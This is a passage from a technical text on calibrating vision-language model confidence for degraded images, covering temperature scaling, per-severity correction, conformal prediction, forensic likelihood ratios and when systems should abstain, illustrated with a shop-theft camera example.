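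Giving the same confidence for every input would be a problem even for much stronger models. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 systems 273 questions that combined text, sound and pictures or video. Heavy visual noise reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.2% to 73.6%, while defocus blur left it almost unchanged at 83.7%. Human checkers had already removed pictures that were too damaged to interpret. If Gemini always gave 84% confidence, it would be calibrated on the blurred pictures and overconfident by about ten points on the noisy ones.

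### Stated confidence as testimony

All these studies evaluate confidence by comparing it with accuracy. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, argues that calibration suits signals that behave like measurements, such as token probabilities, but is the wrong standard for stated confidence. On this view, "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, like an eyewitness's statement in court, so the speaker should be able to give reasons for it and should become less sure when someone offers a good reason against it.

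On this view, a model deserves trust if its confidence responds to contrary evidence, fits the reasons the model gives, and is consistent across pictures and text. Suppose the model is 90% sure the thief's jacket is navy. If the user explains that the shop's lamps give black cloth a blue tint, the model should become less confident. If the user instead only asks "Are you sure?", the model has no new evidence and should stay at 90%.

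The paper illustrates the argument with a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, on 30 image-classification items. The testers added noise, covered part of the picture, challenged the answer in words, or applied pressure without giving a reason. Claude gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its confidence stayed near the maximum when the images were mildly damaged, even as the evidence it cited became weaker. A test of 30 items on one model can't establish how common this failure is.

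High confidence can be correct even when the input is mildly damaged. If a little noise makes wing markings harder to see but the model still names 98% of the birds correctly, 98% is the right confidence. To stay calibrated, the model's confidence should fall only as much as its accuracy does.

The main argument for keeping calibration as the test is that people act on these numbers. The shop owner deciding whether to accuse someone needs to know how often such answers are right, wherever the number came from. A model can also respond to evidence in the right direction but mislead by responding far too little, as when its confidence drops from 99% to 95% while its accuracy drops from 99% to 22%.

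Calibration can also cover much of what the testimony argument asks for, if testers check it separately in each situation:

P(answer is right | confidence = c, situation = s) = c

The situations tested could include an undamaged picture, a noisy picture, a good objection and an objection with no substance. A model would fail this test if it stayed 90% confident after a good objection when only 60% of such answers were right. The testimony paper accepts that aggregate calibration detects overconfidence, but argues that it misses a model's failure to respond to evidence. Testing each situation separately would catch many of those failures, though nobody can test every objection a user might raise.

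Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, which compares Qwen3-VL models before and after training with the *VL-Calibration* method. Training made the four-billion-parameter model's stated confidence much more useful by the usual measures, reducing average ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raising AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764.

But the trained model's confidence depended very little on its reasoning. When Yang and colleagues blocked its access to everything it had written before stating its confidence, its average confidence rose slightly on eight of ten tests. They also found no systematic fall in confidence after the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". The model may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right without learning to notice when it has made a mistake on a particular one.

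Confidence of that kind stops being useful when something unusual affects the picture, such as a tinted lamp or a messaging app that alters colours, and the model doesn't adjust. Reasons are also most useful to the user in these cases. An answer of "60%, because the lamp makes navy and black look alike" gives the shop owner a reason to look for a frame where the man is near the window.

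## Correcting confidence for degraded inputs

A developer with a record of a model's past answers can correct its confidence without retraining it. If the model was right 93% of the time when it gave 90% confidence, the developer replaces 90% with 93%. The correction is reliable only for inputs like those in the record, and most records contain few degraded images, such as stills from a shop camera at dusk.

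### Temperature scaling

Neural networks often need their confidence corrected even on clean pictures. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared a five-layer network with a 110-layer one on photographs from 100 categories. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, further training can reduce the training loss only by raising confidence. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities became less reliable.

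Their preferred remedy was *temperature scaling*. A network gives each possible answer j a raw score zⱼ, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

confidence = maxⱼ [exp(zⱼ/T) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)]

A temperature T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the answers, and one below 1 concentrates it. Developers choose T by finding the value that minimises −Σ log(probability given to the right answer) on labelled examples, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes.

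Suppose a model gives "navy" a score of 2.2 and "black" a score of 0, which makes it 90% confident in navy. At temperature T = 2, its confidence falls to 75%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 99%. Navy remains the top answer at every temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

A single temperature can't make every correction. Confidence in the top answer can't fall below 50% when there are two options, or below 25% when there are four. Stated confidence has a similar limit, because it usually comes as one number without scores for the other options. If the developer converts a stated 90% to log odds and divides by T, the result always stays above 50%. Lowering it to 30% takes a second setting, as in *Platt scaling*:

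corrected confidence = σ(az + b)

Here z is the score or log odds, σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and b moves all the values up or down together. A simpler method, *histogram binning*, groups answers by confidence and replaces each group's confidence with its measured accuracy.

### Why a correction from clean pictures fails

Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit a correction come from the same distribution as the cases it will be applied to. Suppose that when a model states 90% confidence, it is right 93% of the time on clean pictures, 80% after heavy compression and 30% in near darkness. A correction fitted on clean pictures raises 90% to 93% for all three. This widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 points to 13 on the compressed pictures and from 60 to 63 in near darkness. Ferdous's temperature setting failed in severe low light for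 the same reason.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison of methods under distribution shift, including on increasingly damaged images. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on data like the data used to fit it, but fell behind on strongly shifted data. Combining the predictions of several separately trained networks generally held up best.

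More elaborate corrections can fail too, sometimes by overstating uncertainty. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, examined ViLU, a small network that learns to predict another model's errors. It worked on photographs of lynxes, but on cartoon lynxes it gave high uncertainty whether the model was right or wrong. Their alternative keeps updating its description of typical inputs as unlabelled pictures arrive, and they report that it outperforms fixed methods. However, the updates rely on the model's own predictions of what each picture shows, so a run of misread dark frames could make the description less accurate.

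### A separate correction for each severity

The most direct remedy is to measure accuracy on pictures with the same kind of damage as the one in question. For questions about jacket colours, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what happened to the case picture and in what order, as far as anyone knows. The forwarded copy, for example, went through dim light, export and a messaging app.
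2. Collect clean pictures of jackets whose true colours are known, such as staged frames from the shop in full light.
3. Damage copies of these pictures in the same way and order, at several severities. Sending them through the real app is better than imitating it with a general compression program.
4. Ask the model about every version, using the prompt and settings it will have in practice. Record its confidence, and mark the answer against the real jacket rather than against what the damaged picture seems to show.
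5. For each severity, group the answers by confidence and calculate the accuracy of each group. Use these accuracies as the corrected values, or fit a Platt curve if the groups are small.
6. Check the corrections on photographs that played no part in fitting them. All versions of one photograph must go to the same side of this split, or the check will include near-duplicates of the fitting data.

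The quantity measured in the fifth step is

accuracy(c, s) = right answers with confidence c at severity s ÷ all answers with confidence c at severity s

The table gives illustrative figures for a question with four possible colours. The developer has kept collecting answers until every group has 200.

| Stated confidence | Clean pictures | Heavy compression | Near darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 (186 right) | 0.80 (160 right) | 0.30 (60 right) |
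| 0.6 | 0.70 (140 right) | 0.50 (100 right) | 0.28 (56 right) |

If the model states 0.9 for a heavily compressed copy, the system should report 0.80. Pooling clean, heavily compressed and dark pictures would turn every stated 0.9 into 0.68, which is 0.25 too low for clean pictures and 0.38 too high for dark ones.

In near darkness, the corrected values are calibrated but almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. A stated confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.30 and a stated 0.6 becomes 0.28, both close to the 0.25 accuracy expected from guessing.

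The method needs a lot of labelled answers. If 16 out of 20 answers are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, and with 160 out of 200 it narrows to about 74% to 85%. Measuring five confidence groups at four severities, with 200 answers for each combination, would take 4,000 answers for one model and one kind of question. A developer who updates the model or the prompt has to measure again.

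### When the severity is only an estimate

Someone who has only the neighbour's copy may not know how dark the original frame was, because the phone could have brightened it. Suppose the user thinks there is a 60% chance that the picture was only heavily compressed and a 40% chance that it came from near darkness. Averaging the two accuracies, as with the uncertain history of the copy earlier, turns a stated 0.9 into

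0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60

But the model's confidence is also evidence about the severity. If the model states 0.9 for 80% of compressed pictures and only 40% of dark ones, a stated 0.9 makes compression more likely. The weights become proportional to 0.60 × 0.80 and 0.40 × 0.40, which gives 75% and 25%:

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.675

The system should report about 0.68, and add that the figure would be 0.80 for compression alone and 0.30 for near darkness. From this range, the user can judge how much finding the original frame would help. If nobody can weight the two severities even roughly, only the range is justified, and a cautious user should plan for 0.30.

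Estimating accuracy between two tested severities can also mislead. In Ferdous's test, Qwen2-VL was right 92% of the time in moderate low light and 22% in severe low light. A straight line between these figures gives 57% at the midpoint, but accuracy may drop suddenly at some brightness before or after the midpoint. The developer should test more levels between the two severities.

### Separating perception from reasoning

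A wrong answer about the jacket may come from misreading the picture or from reasoning badly about it, and darkness should mainly increase misreadings. *VL-Calibration*, the training method that gives a model separate confidence scores for what it sees and for its reasoning, could help identify which of the two caused the error.

The difficulty in training is that nobody has marked whether each of the model's descriptions of a picture is correct. The method therefore uses a substitute. It hides a random 80% of the image patches and compares the model's token probabilities for its description with and without them. If they hardly change, the description probably came from the model's expectations rather than from the picture. The method also measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and combines the two:

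visual certainty = log D − log H

D is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and H is the average token entropy. Certainty is high when the description depends on the picture and the model assigns the description's words high probability. Training rewards the model when its visual confidence is close to this value, after rescaling, and when its combined confidence is close to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

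Across 13 tests, this reduced the average ECE of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best competing method. For the eight-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071. The results varied by subject, and the smaller model's ECE on MMMU-Pro was still 0.335. The tests used ordinary pictures, so they don't establish that visual confidence falls by the right amount as a picture gets darker. A developer could check this by recording both scores during the severity measurements.

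The combined score would need the same check. In the earlier example, a visual confidence of 30% and a reasoning confidence of 90% gave a combined score of 45%. But if both steps have to be right and their errors are independent, the chance of a right answer is 27%.

### Forensic likelihood ratios

Forensic examiners have a similar problem when they compare a voice on a bad phone line with a recorded police interview, or a face in a shop still with a custody photograph. A comparison program may return a similarity of 0.42, which means nothing until someone knows how often such scores occur. The examiner needs reference pairs that show the same person and others that show different people:

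LR(score) = P(score | same person, case conditions) ÷ P(score | different people, case conditions)

For continuous scores, the two probabilities are densities. The reference pairs should reproduce the mismatch in the case, so if the case compares a dark still with a sharp custody photograph, each pair should contain one of each. In pairs that show different people, those people should also resemble those who could plausibly have been the thief, since a program can easily separate a young man from an old woman.

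Examiners often estimate the likelihood ratio by fitting the same kind of curve as Platt scaling, then subtracting the log odds of a same-person pair in the reference set to remove the base rate. Suppose half the reference pairs show the same person and a certain score corresponds to 90% confidence. The likelihood ratio is then 9. If other evidence gives a man a 1% chance of being the thief, the score raises that chance to only about 8%. Reporting 90% would mean assuming he had an even chance of being the thief before anyone looked at the pictures.

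The standard check is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*:

Cllr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

Large ratios in the wrong direction raise the score the most. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always reports a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores 1. A system that scores above 1 is worse than having no comparison.

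Merino and colleagues' counts of accepted face pairs give a likelihood ratio for passing ArcFace's threshold. It was 15.5 with 10 pixels between the pupils and 0.29 with 5. The table applies the cost formula to the same counts:

| Pictures tested | Source of the ratios | LR if accepted | LR if rejected | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 10-pixel pairs | 15.5 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 5 pixels | 10-pixel pairs | 15.5 | 0.03 | 3.36 |
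| 5 pixels | 5-pixel pairs | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.83 |

Using the 10-pixel ratios for the smaller faces would be far worse than ignoring the program. Matched reference pairs bring the cost below 1, but the resulting ratios provide little useful information. The first and last rows somewhat overstate performance because the ratios were fitted and tested on the same few pairs. Those pairs were also unusually hard, so these ratios wouldn't suit an ordinary case.

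*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison et al., 2021) recommends testing a system with recordings that represent the relevant population and reflect the conditions of the case, including any mismatch between the two recordings being compared. Good results on studio recordings therefore don't validate a system for a noisy phone call.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

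*Conformal prediction* takes a different approach. Instead of attaching a probability to one answer, it returns a set of answers that will contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.10.
2. For each of n labelled examples, calculate how poorly the right answer fits the model's output. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
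3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 examples and α = 0.10, the cutoff is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85. The system then returns every colour with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives navy 0.55, black 0.30, grey 0.10 and brown 0.05, the answer is "navy or black".

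The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new case in among the examples would make no statistical difference. Ignoring ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest of the other 99. The hit rate holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model gives larger sets. Researchers call this rate "coverage", a term also used for the share of cases a system answers.

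Azad and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models on six collections of multiple-choice questions, setting the cutoff on half of each collection and testing on the other half. The sets reached the 90% target in most cases and fell slightly short in the rest, but their sizes varied greatly. With the score described above, InternVL3-8B's sets averaged one option per question on school science and 6.8 on MMMU-Pro, where a set may contain the right answer and still be too large to be of much use.

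That test involved no shift, because both halves came from the same collection. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, set the cutoff on ordinary photographs and tested it on other pictures. They used CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, models that label a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. On drawings of the same 1,000 kinds of object, the hit rate was about 86%, below the 90% target.

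The 86% hit rate was an average over the 1,000 categories, and the easy ones raised it enough to make the failure look mild. The rate was below 70% for 10% to 12% of categories and zero for the worst. With about 50 drawings per category, a category whose true rate was 90% would almost never fall below 70% by chance. The set nearly always contained the right category when a model's top answer was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when the top answer was wrong.

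Nothing that Sharma and Dutta measured on the photographs identified the failing categories. A category's accuracy and confidence on photographs each correlated at less than 0.2 with its hit rate on drawings. Setting a separate cutoff for each category helped on photographs but didn't carry over to drawings. Raising CLIP's target to 99.9% brought its worst category up only to 31%, even though its sets then averaged 453 categories. Larger models were more accurate, but about as many categories failed.

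Separate cutoffs fitted on labelled drawings did help, raising the worst category's hit rate to about 75%. With only 15 labelled drawings per category, or 15,000 in all, that hit rate reached about 53%. A developer with a few categories, such as jacket colours, would need far fewer labels.

Degraded photographs caused similar problems. Sharma and Dutta applied noise, JPEG compression and motion blur at five severities. From the mildest to the harshest, the average hit rate fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP and from 88.5% to 70% for SigLIP. Under the heaviest noise, SigLIP's rate was 53%, even though the three models' sets had grown to between 146 and 271 categories. In a test with blurred photographs of cars, the average stayed near 91% until the harshest level, but the lowest rate for any car model was between 9% and 20% at every level.

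Setting the cutoff on pictures harder than the expected ones was safer. CLIP's hit rate was 93% on photographs when the cutoff was set on drawings, but 86% on drawings when it was set on photographs. This supports choosing the harsher of two plausible severities when in doubt, although it makes the prediction sets larger. Sharma and Dutta caution that the pattern may not hold beyond the collections they tested, and that this approach corrects only the average hit rate.

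### Reweighting the reference data

If the reference data contain the right kinds of picture in the wrong proportions, a developer can reweight them. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = how common inputs like x are in use ÷ how common they are in the reference data

Suppose the reference data contain 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, 800 about clean pictures and 200 about heavily compressed ones. With the accuracies in the earlier table, the overall accuracy is 90.4%. In use, only 20% of such answers concern clean pictures and 80% concern compressed ones. Each clean example therefore gets a weight of 0.25 and each compressed example a weight of 4, and the weighted accuracy is 82.6%. The correction has a cost in precision, because the 1,000 weighted examples are worth only about 308 unweighted ones:

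(Σw)² ÷ Σw² = 1,000² ÷ 3,250 ≈ 308

Reweighting assumes that each kind of input has the same chance of error in both settings and that only the mix has changed. It also needs reference examples of each kind of input in the new data. If the reference data contain a single near-dark frame and half the new pictures are near-dark, that one frame gets a weight of 500 and largely determines the result. If the reference data contain no near-dark frames, the formula divides by zero. Software may replace the result with a large finite number, but the reference data still have no near-dark frame with a checked answer.

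Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study when it is possible to guarantee that a system will answer at least a share β of new cases and get at most a share α of those answers wrong. Their procedure sorts labelled reference cases and unlabelled new ones into groups fixed in advance, estimates a weight for each group, and tests a list of confidence thresholds. For each threshold, it calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate and a cautious lower limit on the share answered. If a threshold passes both tests, the procedure certifies it. Otherwise it refuses to certify the system, which is different from abstaining on a single question.

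The main guarantees require the reference data to overlap with the new cases. A separate result covers cases with no counterpart in the reference data. If such cases make up a share u of the new ones, no valid procedure can reliably certify the system when

u > 1 − (1 − α)β

For a system that must answer 60% of cases with at most 10% errors, the limit is 46% unfamiliar cases. At that limit, the system can answer at most 54 familiar cases out of every 100, so it must also answer at least six unfamiliar ones. If it gets all six wrong, its error rate is 10% even if every other answer is right. The reference data can't rule this out, because they would look the same whether the system was always right or always wrong on unfamiliar cases. Below the limit, a certificate may be possible, but errors on familiar cases also count toward the 10%.

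Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on text, with reference questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and new questions about news stories. They again required a model to answer at least 60% of the questions with an error rate of at most 10%. The procedure did not approve Llama-3-8B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash in any of the 1,000 runs for each model. After checking the answers to the news questions, they estimated that Llama could have answered only 5% of them at that error rate, and DeepSeek 21%. A simpler method without safety margins approved Llama in 99.9% of runs, and Llama's error rate was 27.8%.

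The safety margins can also block systems that should be approved. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified a system in only eight, while a version given the true weights did so in 583. Neither version issued a false certificate.

Suppose half the shop's frames are near-dark and the reference data contain none. A system that must answer 60% of questions can't get a certificate, because half is above the 46% limit. If the owner lowers the requirement to 50%, the system could answer only questions about the brighter frames, provided at most 10% of those answers are wrong. To have it answer questions about the dark frames too, someone has to collect dark frames with known answers and measure how often the model is right.

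## Deciding when to answer and when to abstain

Once a developer has corrected a model's confidence, the system still has to decide whether to answer. If the model estimates from the forwarded copy that there is an 80% chance the thief's jacket was navy, that answer is probably useful to a neighbour looking through other footage, but a police officer about to stop someone in a navy jacket needs more certainty.

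### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer is worth R points, a wrong answer costs W points, and giving no answer is worth A points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worth pR − (1 − p)W on average. The system should answer when this is more than A, which happens when

p > (W + A) ÷ (R + W)

This is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the probabilities are correct, no other rule rejects fewer cases at the same error rate.

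With +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for none, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. An answer that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.5 points on average. But if a model states 90% confidence and is right only 55% of the time, each answer is worth

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 4 = −1.25

Suppose a system gains one point for a correct answer, loses four for a wrong one, and scores zero for abstaining. It answers only when its expected score is above zero. If its confidence is 90% but its answers are right only 55% of the time, it calculates an expected gain of half a point per answer but actually loses an average of one and a quarter. Once its confidence is corrected to 55%, it abstains under the same rule.

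Developers can also put the threshold in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, as in the example. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

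The threshold depends on what someone will do with the answer. These point values are invented, with 0 for no answer:

| Use of the answer | Right | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a jacket colour to look for in other footage | +1 | −0.5 | 33% |
| Give police the colour as part of a description | +1 | −4 | 80% |
| Name a man as the thief | +1 | −99 | 99% |

Naming the wrong person can get an innocent man arrested, whereas a wrong lead wastes a few minutes. A privacy rule may also forbid naming anyone, however likely the name is to be correct.

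Abstaining is rarely worth exactly zero points. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of a medical system that orders more tests and a phone system that passes a caller to a person. If abstaining prompts the shop owner to find a clearer frame, it may be worth 0.3 points, which raises the threshold for answering from 80% to 86%. If it makes the police drop a promising search, it may be worth −0.5 points, which lowers the threshold to 70%.

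*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds for each level of damage would work similarly. In the earlier illustrative figures, answers with a stated confidence of 90% were correct 93% of the time on clean pictures and 30% of the time in near darkness, so a system could accept those answers for clean pictures and abstain on all dark ones, whatever the stated confidence.

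### Choosing an error rate instead of costs

Many people can't put a number on the harm of a wrong answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They suggest setting the highest acceptable error rate instead, and answering as many cases as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, as opposed to the cost-based model.

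The *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. Each point represents a threshold the system could use. System B from the first section, for example, can answer every case with a 10% error rate or 80% of cases with a 5% error rate. A system with no discrimination has a flat curve.

Geifman and El-Yaniv choose a point by sorting labelled examples by confidence and searching for a threshold whose error rate is low enough. Because a small sample can have few errors by luck, they calculate an upper limit on the true error rate for each threshold they try. For example, if a threshold lets through 100 test answers and all are right, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would get 100 right in a row about 5% of the time.

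On ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% while the network answered more than 78% of cases. On ImageNet, where an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's top five, it guaranteed at most 2% while the network answered almost 60%. Each guarantee had a 99.9% chance of holding, but only for new pictures from the same distribution as the examples used to choose the threshold, so a threshold chosen on clear photographs has no such guarantee for forwarded copies.

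An error limit can also permit answers that Chow's rule would forbid. Suppose a system may get at most 10% of its answers wrong. It answers 80 questions about clear photographs with 99% accuracy and 20 about dark frames with 55% accuracy. The system meets its limit, with 0.8 + 9 = 9.8 expected errors in 100 answers. But with the costs used earlier, an answer about a dark frame loses 1.25 points on average. The shop owner with the dark frame doesn't benefit from the system's accuracy on other people's photographs, so the limit should apply to each kind of input separately.

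A system that must never make an error may be unable to answer anything. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this case, assuming that one of the rules a system considers is perfect. The system can then keep every rule that fits its training examples and answer only when they all agree. It never makes a mistake this way, and no other error-free strategy can answer more often. But even for simple rules that separate two classes with a straight boundary, some data distributions would force it to reject every case. The assumption also fails for a blurred still if two different faces could have produced the same pixels.

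### Thresholds on unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, showed early on that a single threshold can fail on a mixture of inputs. They trained BERT, a language model now long obsolete, on questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an even mix of similar questions and questions from other collections, such as news and trivia.

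When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore accept answers to unfamiliar questions that were probably wrong, and a higher threshold would reject answers to familiar questions that were probably right.

Kamath and colleagues trained a small program to predict BERT's mistakes from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Its training examples included questions of a kind unfamiliar to BERT, but from a different collection than the test questions. At 80% accuracy, BERT could answer 48% of questions when its own probabilities determined when to abstain, and 56% when the error predictor did. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 75%. The predictor had almost no advantage when all the questions were familiar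 or all were unfamiliar, so its main benefit was making confidence scores comparable between the two kinds. For pictures, a developer could give such a program the brightness, resolution and amount of compression.

The same methods were poor at recognising questions that the passage didn't answer. They scored 54% on a test that included such questions, compared with 49% for always giving the most common response. Unanswerable questions looked much like answerable ones, and low confidence in an answer wasn't a reliable sign that the passage didn't contain one.

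### One threshold, full and reduced evidence

The result of a more recent experiment can be read as either a failure or a success. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model saw up to 18 frames from each video in one run and six in another. The system withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below a threshold.

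| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz calls it a failure that the model's average stated confidence fell by only about 3%, from 0.832 to 0.804, when the model lost two-thirds of its frames. The median stayed at 0.9. On this view, the model should be much less confident after seeing so many fewer frames.

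But confidence should follow accuracy rather than the number of frames, and many of the questions evidently didn't need all 18. Without a threshold, the error rate rose by 3.8 points and average confidence fell by 2.8, a fairly close match. With the 0.71 threshold, the system answered ten percentage points fewer questions and kept its error rate at about 9%, as an operator who chose that threshold to hold errors near that level would want. The threshold would even have withheld the paper's main example of overconfidence, a wrong answer about how one dog held another down, which the model gave with six frames at a confidence of 0.70.

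A separate test that used token probabilities gives better evidence of a failure. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861, so its overconfidence grew from 4.7 points to 8.8. The stable 9% error rate is also uncertain, because with six frames it is based on about 15 mistakes in 161 answers. The true rate could be roughly 6% to 15%.

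Nearly constant confidence does little harm while accuracy is also nearly constant. But if accuracy collapses and confidence barely changes, as Ferdous found in severe low light, a confidence threshold can't catch the errors. Ortiz proposes capping confidence at the highest accuracy the available evidence could support, but hasn't built such a system. A simpler safeguard is to check the evidence before asking the model to interpret it.

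### Is the input fit for the question?

Fingerprint examiners decide whether a mark from a crime scene is good enough to use before they compare it with a suspect's print. If they judge that it has "no value", they don't make the comparison. Looking at the mark alone first also keeps them from reading a faint ridge into it because the suspect's print has one there. For the same reason, a system should judge whether the shop still is usable before it receives a photograph of a suspect.

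Fingerprint examiners are somewhat inconsistent in judging whether a mark is good enough to use. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes research by Eldridge in which examiners often disagreed about whether a mark was suitable, and suitability depended on the purpose. A mark might be good enough to compare with one suspect's print but not for a database search. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners some of the same comparisons again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". Examiners seem to change their minds more about whether the evidence is sufficient than about whether it supports a match.

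Before passing a picture to a model, a program can make a similar check by measuring properties such as brightness, blur or the number of pixels between the eyes, and comparing them with the levels at which the model proved unreliable in tests. The limits must depend on the question. The exported still may be good enough to tell whether the jacket was dark, but not whether this is the man in the photograph.

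A check for near-dark frames is useful because real models often remain 90% confident on them. In principle, a perfectly calibrated model wouldn't need the check, because its confidence would fall to 30% on such frames and it would abstain under Chow's rule. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, but is right 93% of the time on clear frames and 30% on dark ones. If a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −4, answering gains an average of 0.65 points on a clear frame and loses 2.5 on a dark one. A check that catches 90% of dark frames and wrongly rejects 10% of clear ones then raises the average score if more than about 3% of frames are dark.

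Overly strict checks reject good answers. When Ortiz compressed the video frames heavily, the error rate without a threshold rose by only 0.6 points, so a rule against visibly compressed frames would have rejected many usable ones. BERT correctly answered 40% to 50% of the questions in most of the unfamiliar collections, and rejecting every unfamiliar question would have lost those correct answers.

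A quality check also can't detect invented detail. The AI portrait would probably get the best score of the four pictures in the shop case, because it is sharp, bright and free of visible compression. The system needs to check how an input was made before it assesses how clear it looks.

### Asking a model to abstain

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to tell it that it may. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, the published version of their 2025 study, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) tried this with several models, including GPT-4o-mini and models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models sorted photographs into ten categories as the researchers added increasing noise. Without permission to abstain, their accuracy fell sharply. When the prompt included one extra sentence telling them to return "unknown" for ambiguous pictures, they abstained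 more often as the noise increased and were much more accurate when they did answer.

The sentence worked less well with unfamiliar material. In one test, the models had to classify 1,000 genuine heart traces as normal or abnormal and reject 500 patterns of random lines mixed in with them. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random patterns but also almost 890 of the genuine traces, so only 36% of its rejections were correct. Qwen 2 7B made almost no mistakes of either kind.

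The models had the opposite problem with galaxies. They classified 5,000 telescope images by galaxy shape and were less accurate on the images that human volunteers had disagreed about. Letting the models abstain barely helped, because they didn't identify which galaxies were ambiguous. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lacked the knowledge of galaxy shapes needed to recognize ambiguity. A general model could fail in the same way when it compares ears or interprets damage to an unfamiliar kind of document.

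A developer can test the instruction without labelled answers before relying on it. Wang and Nalisnick had each model write 20 captions for every noisy photograph and measured how much the captions differed in meaning. The captions varied more as noise increased, and most for the pictures that the model declined to classify. Captions for galaxies were equally uniform whether or not the volunteers had agreed. If the captions for a developer's blurred stills are as uniform as those for clear ones, the instruction will probably not work on the blurred stills.

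The instruction "Return unknown if the image is ambiguous" also sets no threshold, so a developer can't adjust it to how serious a mistake would be. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method meant to make a model adjust its decisions to a confidence target in the prompt. According to the paper, an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues did not teach models to behave differently at different targets.

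### Adding abstention without losing right answers

Training a model to abstain can make it withhold answers it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) presents ReFrain, a method that limits this loss. It starts with a model already trained for its task, here a small Qwen model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each question includes the option "none of the above".

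ReFrain leaves the model unchanged and adds three steps:

1. A small program learns to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, using the scores the model gives to every possible first token of its answer.
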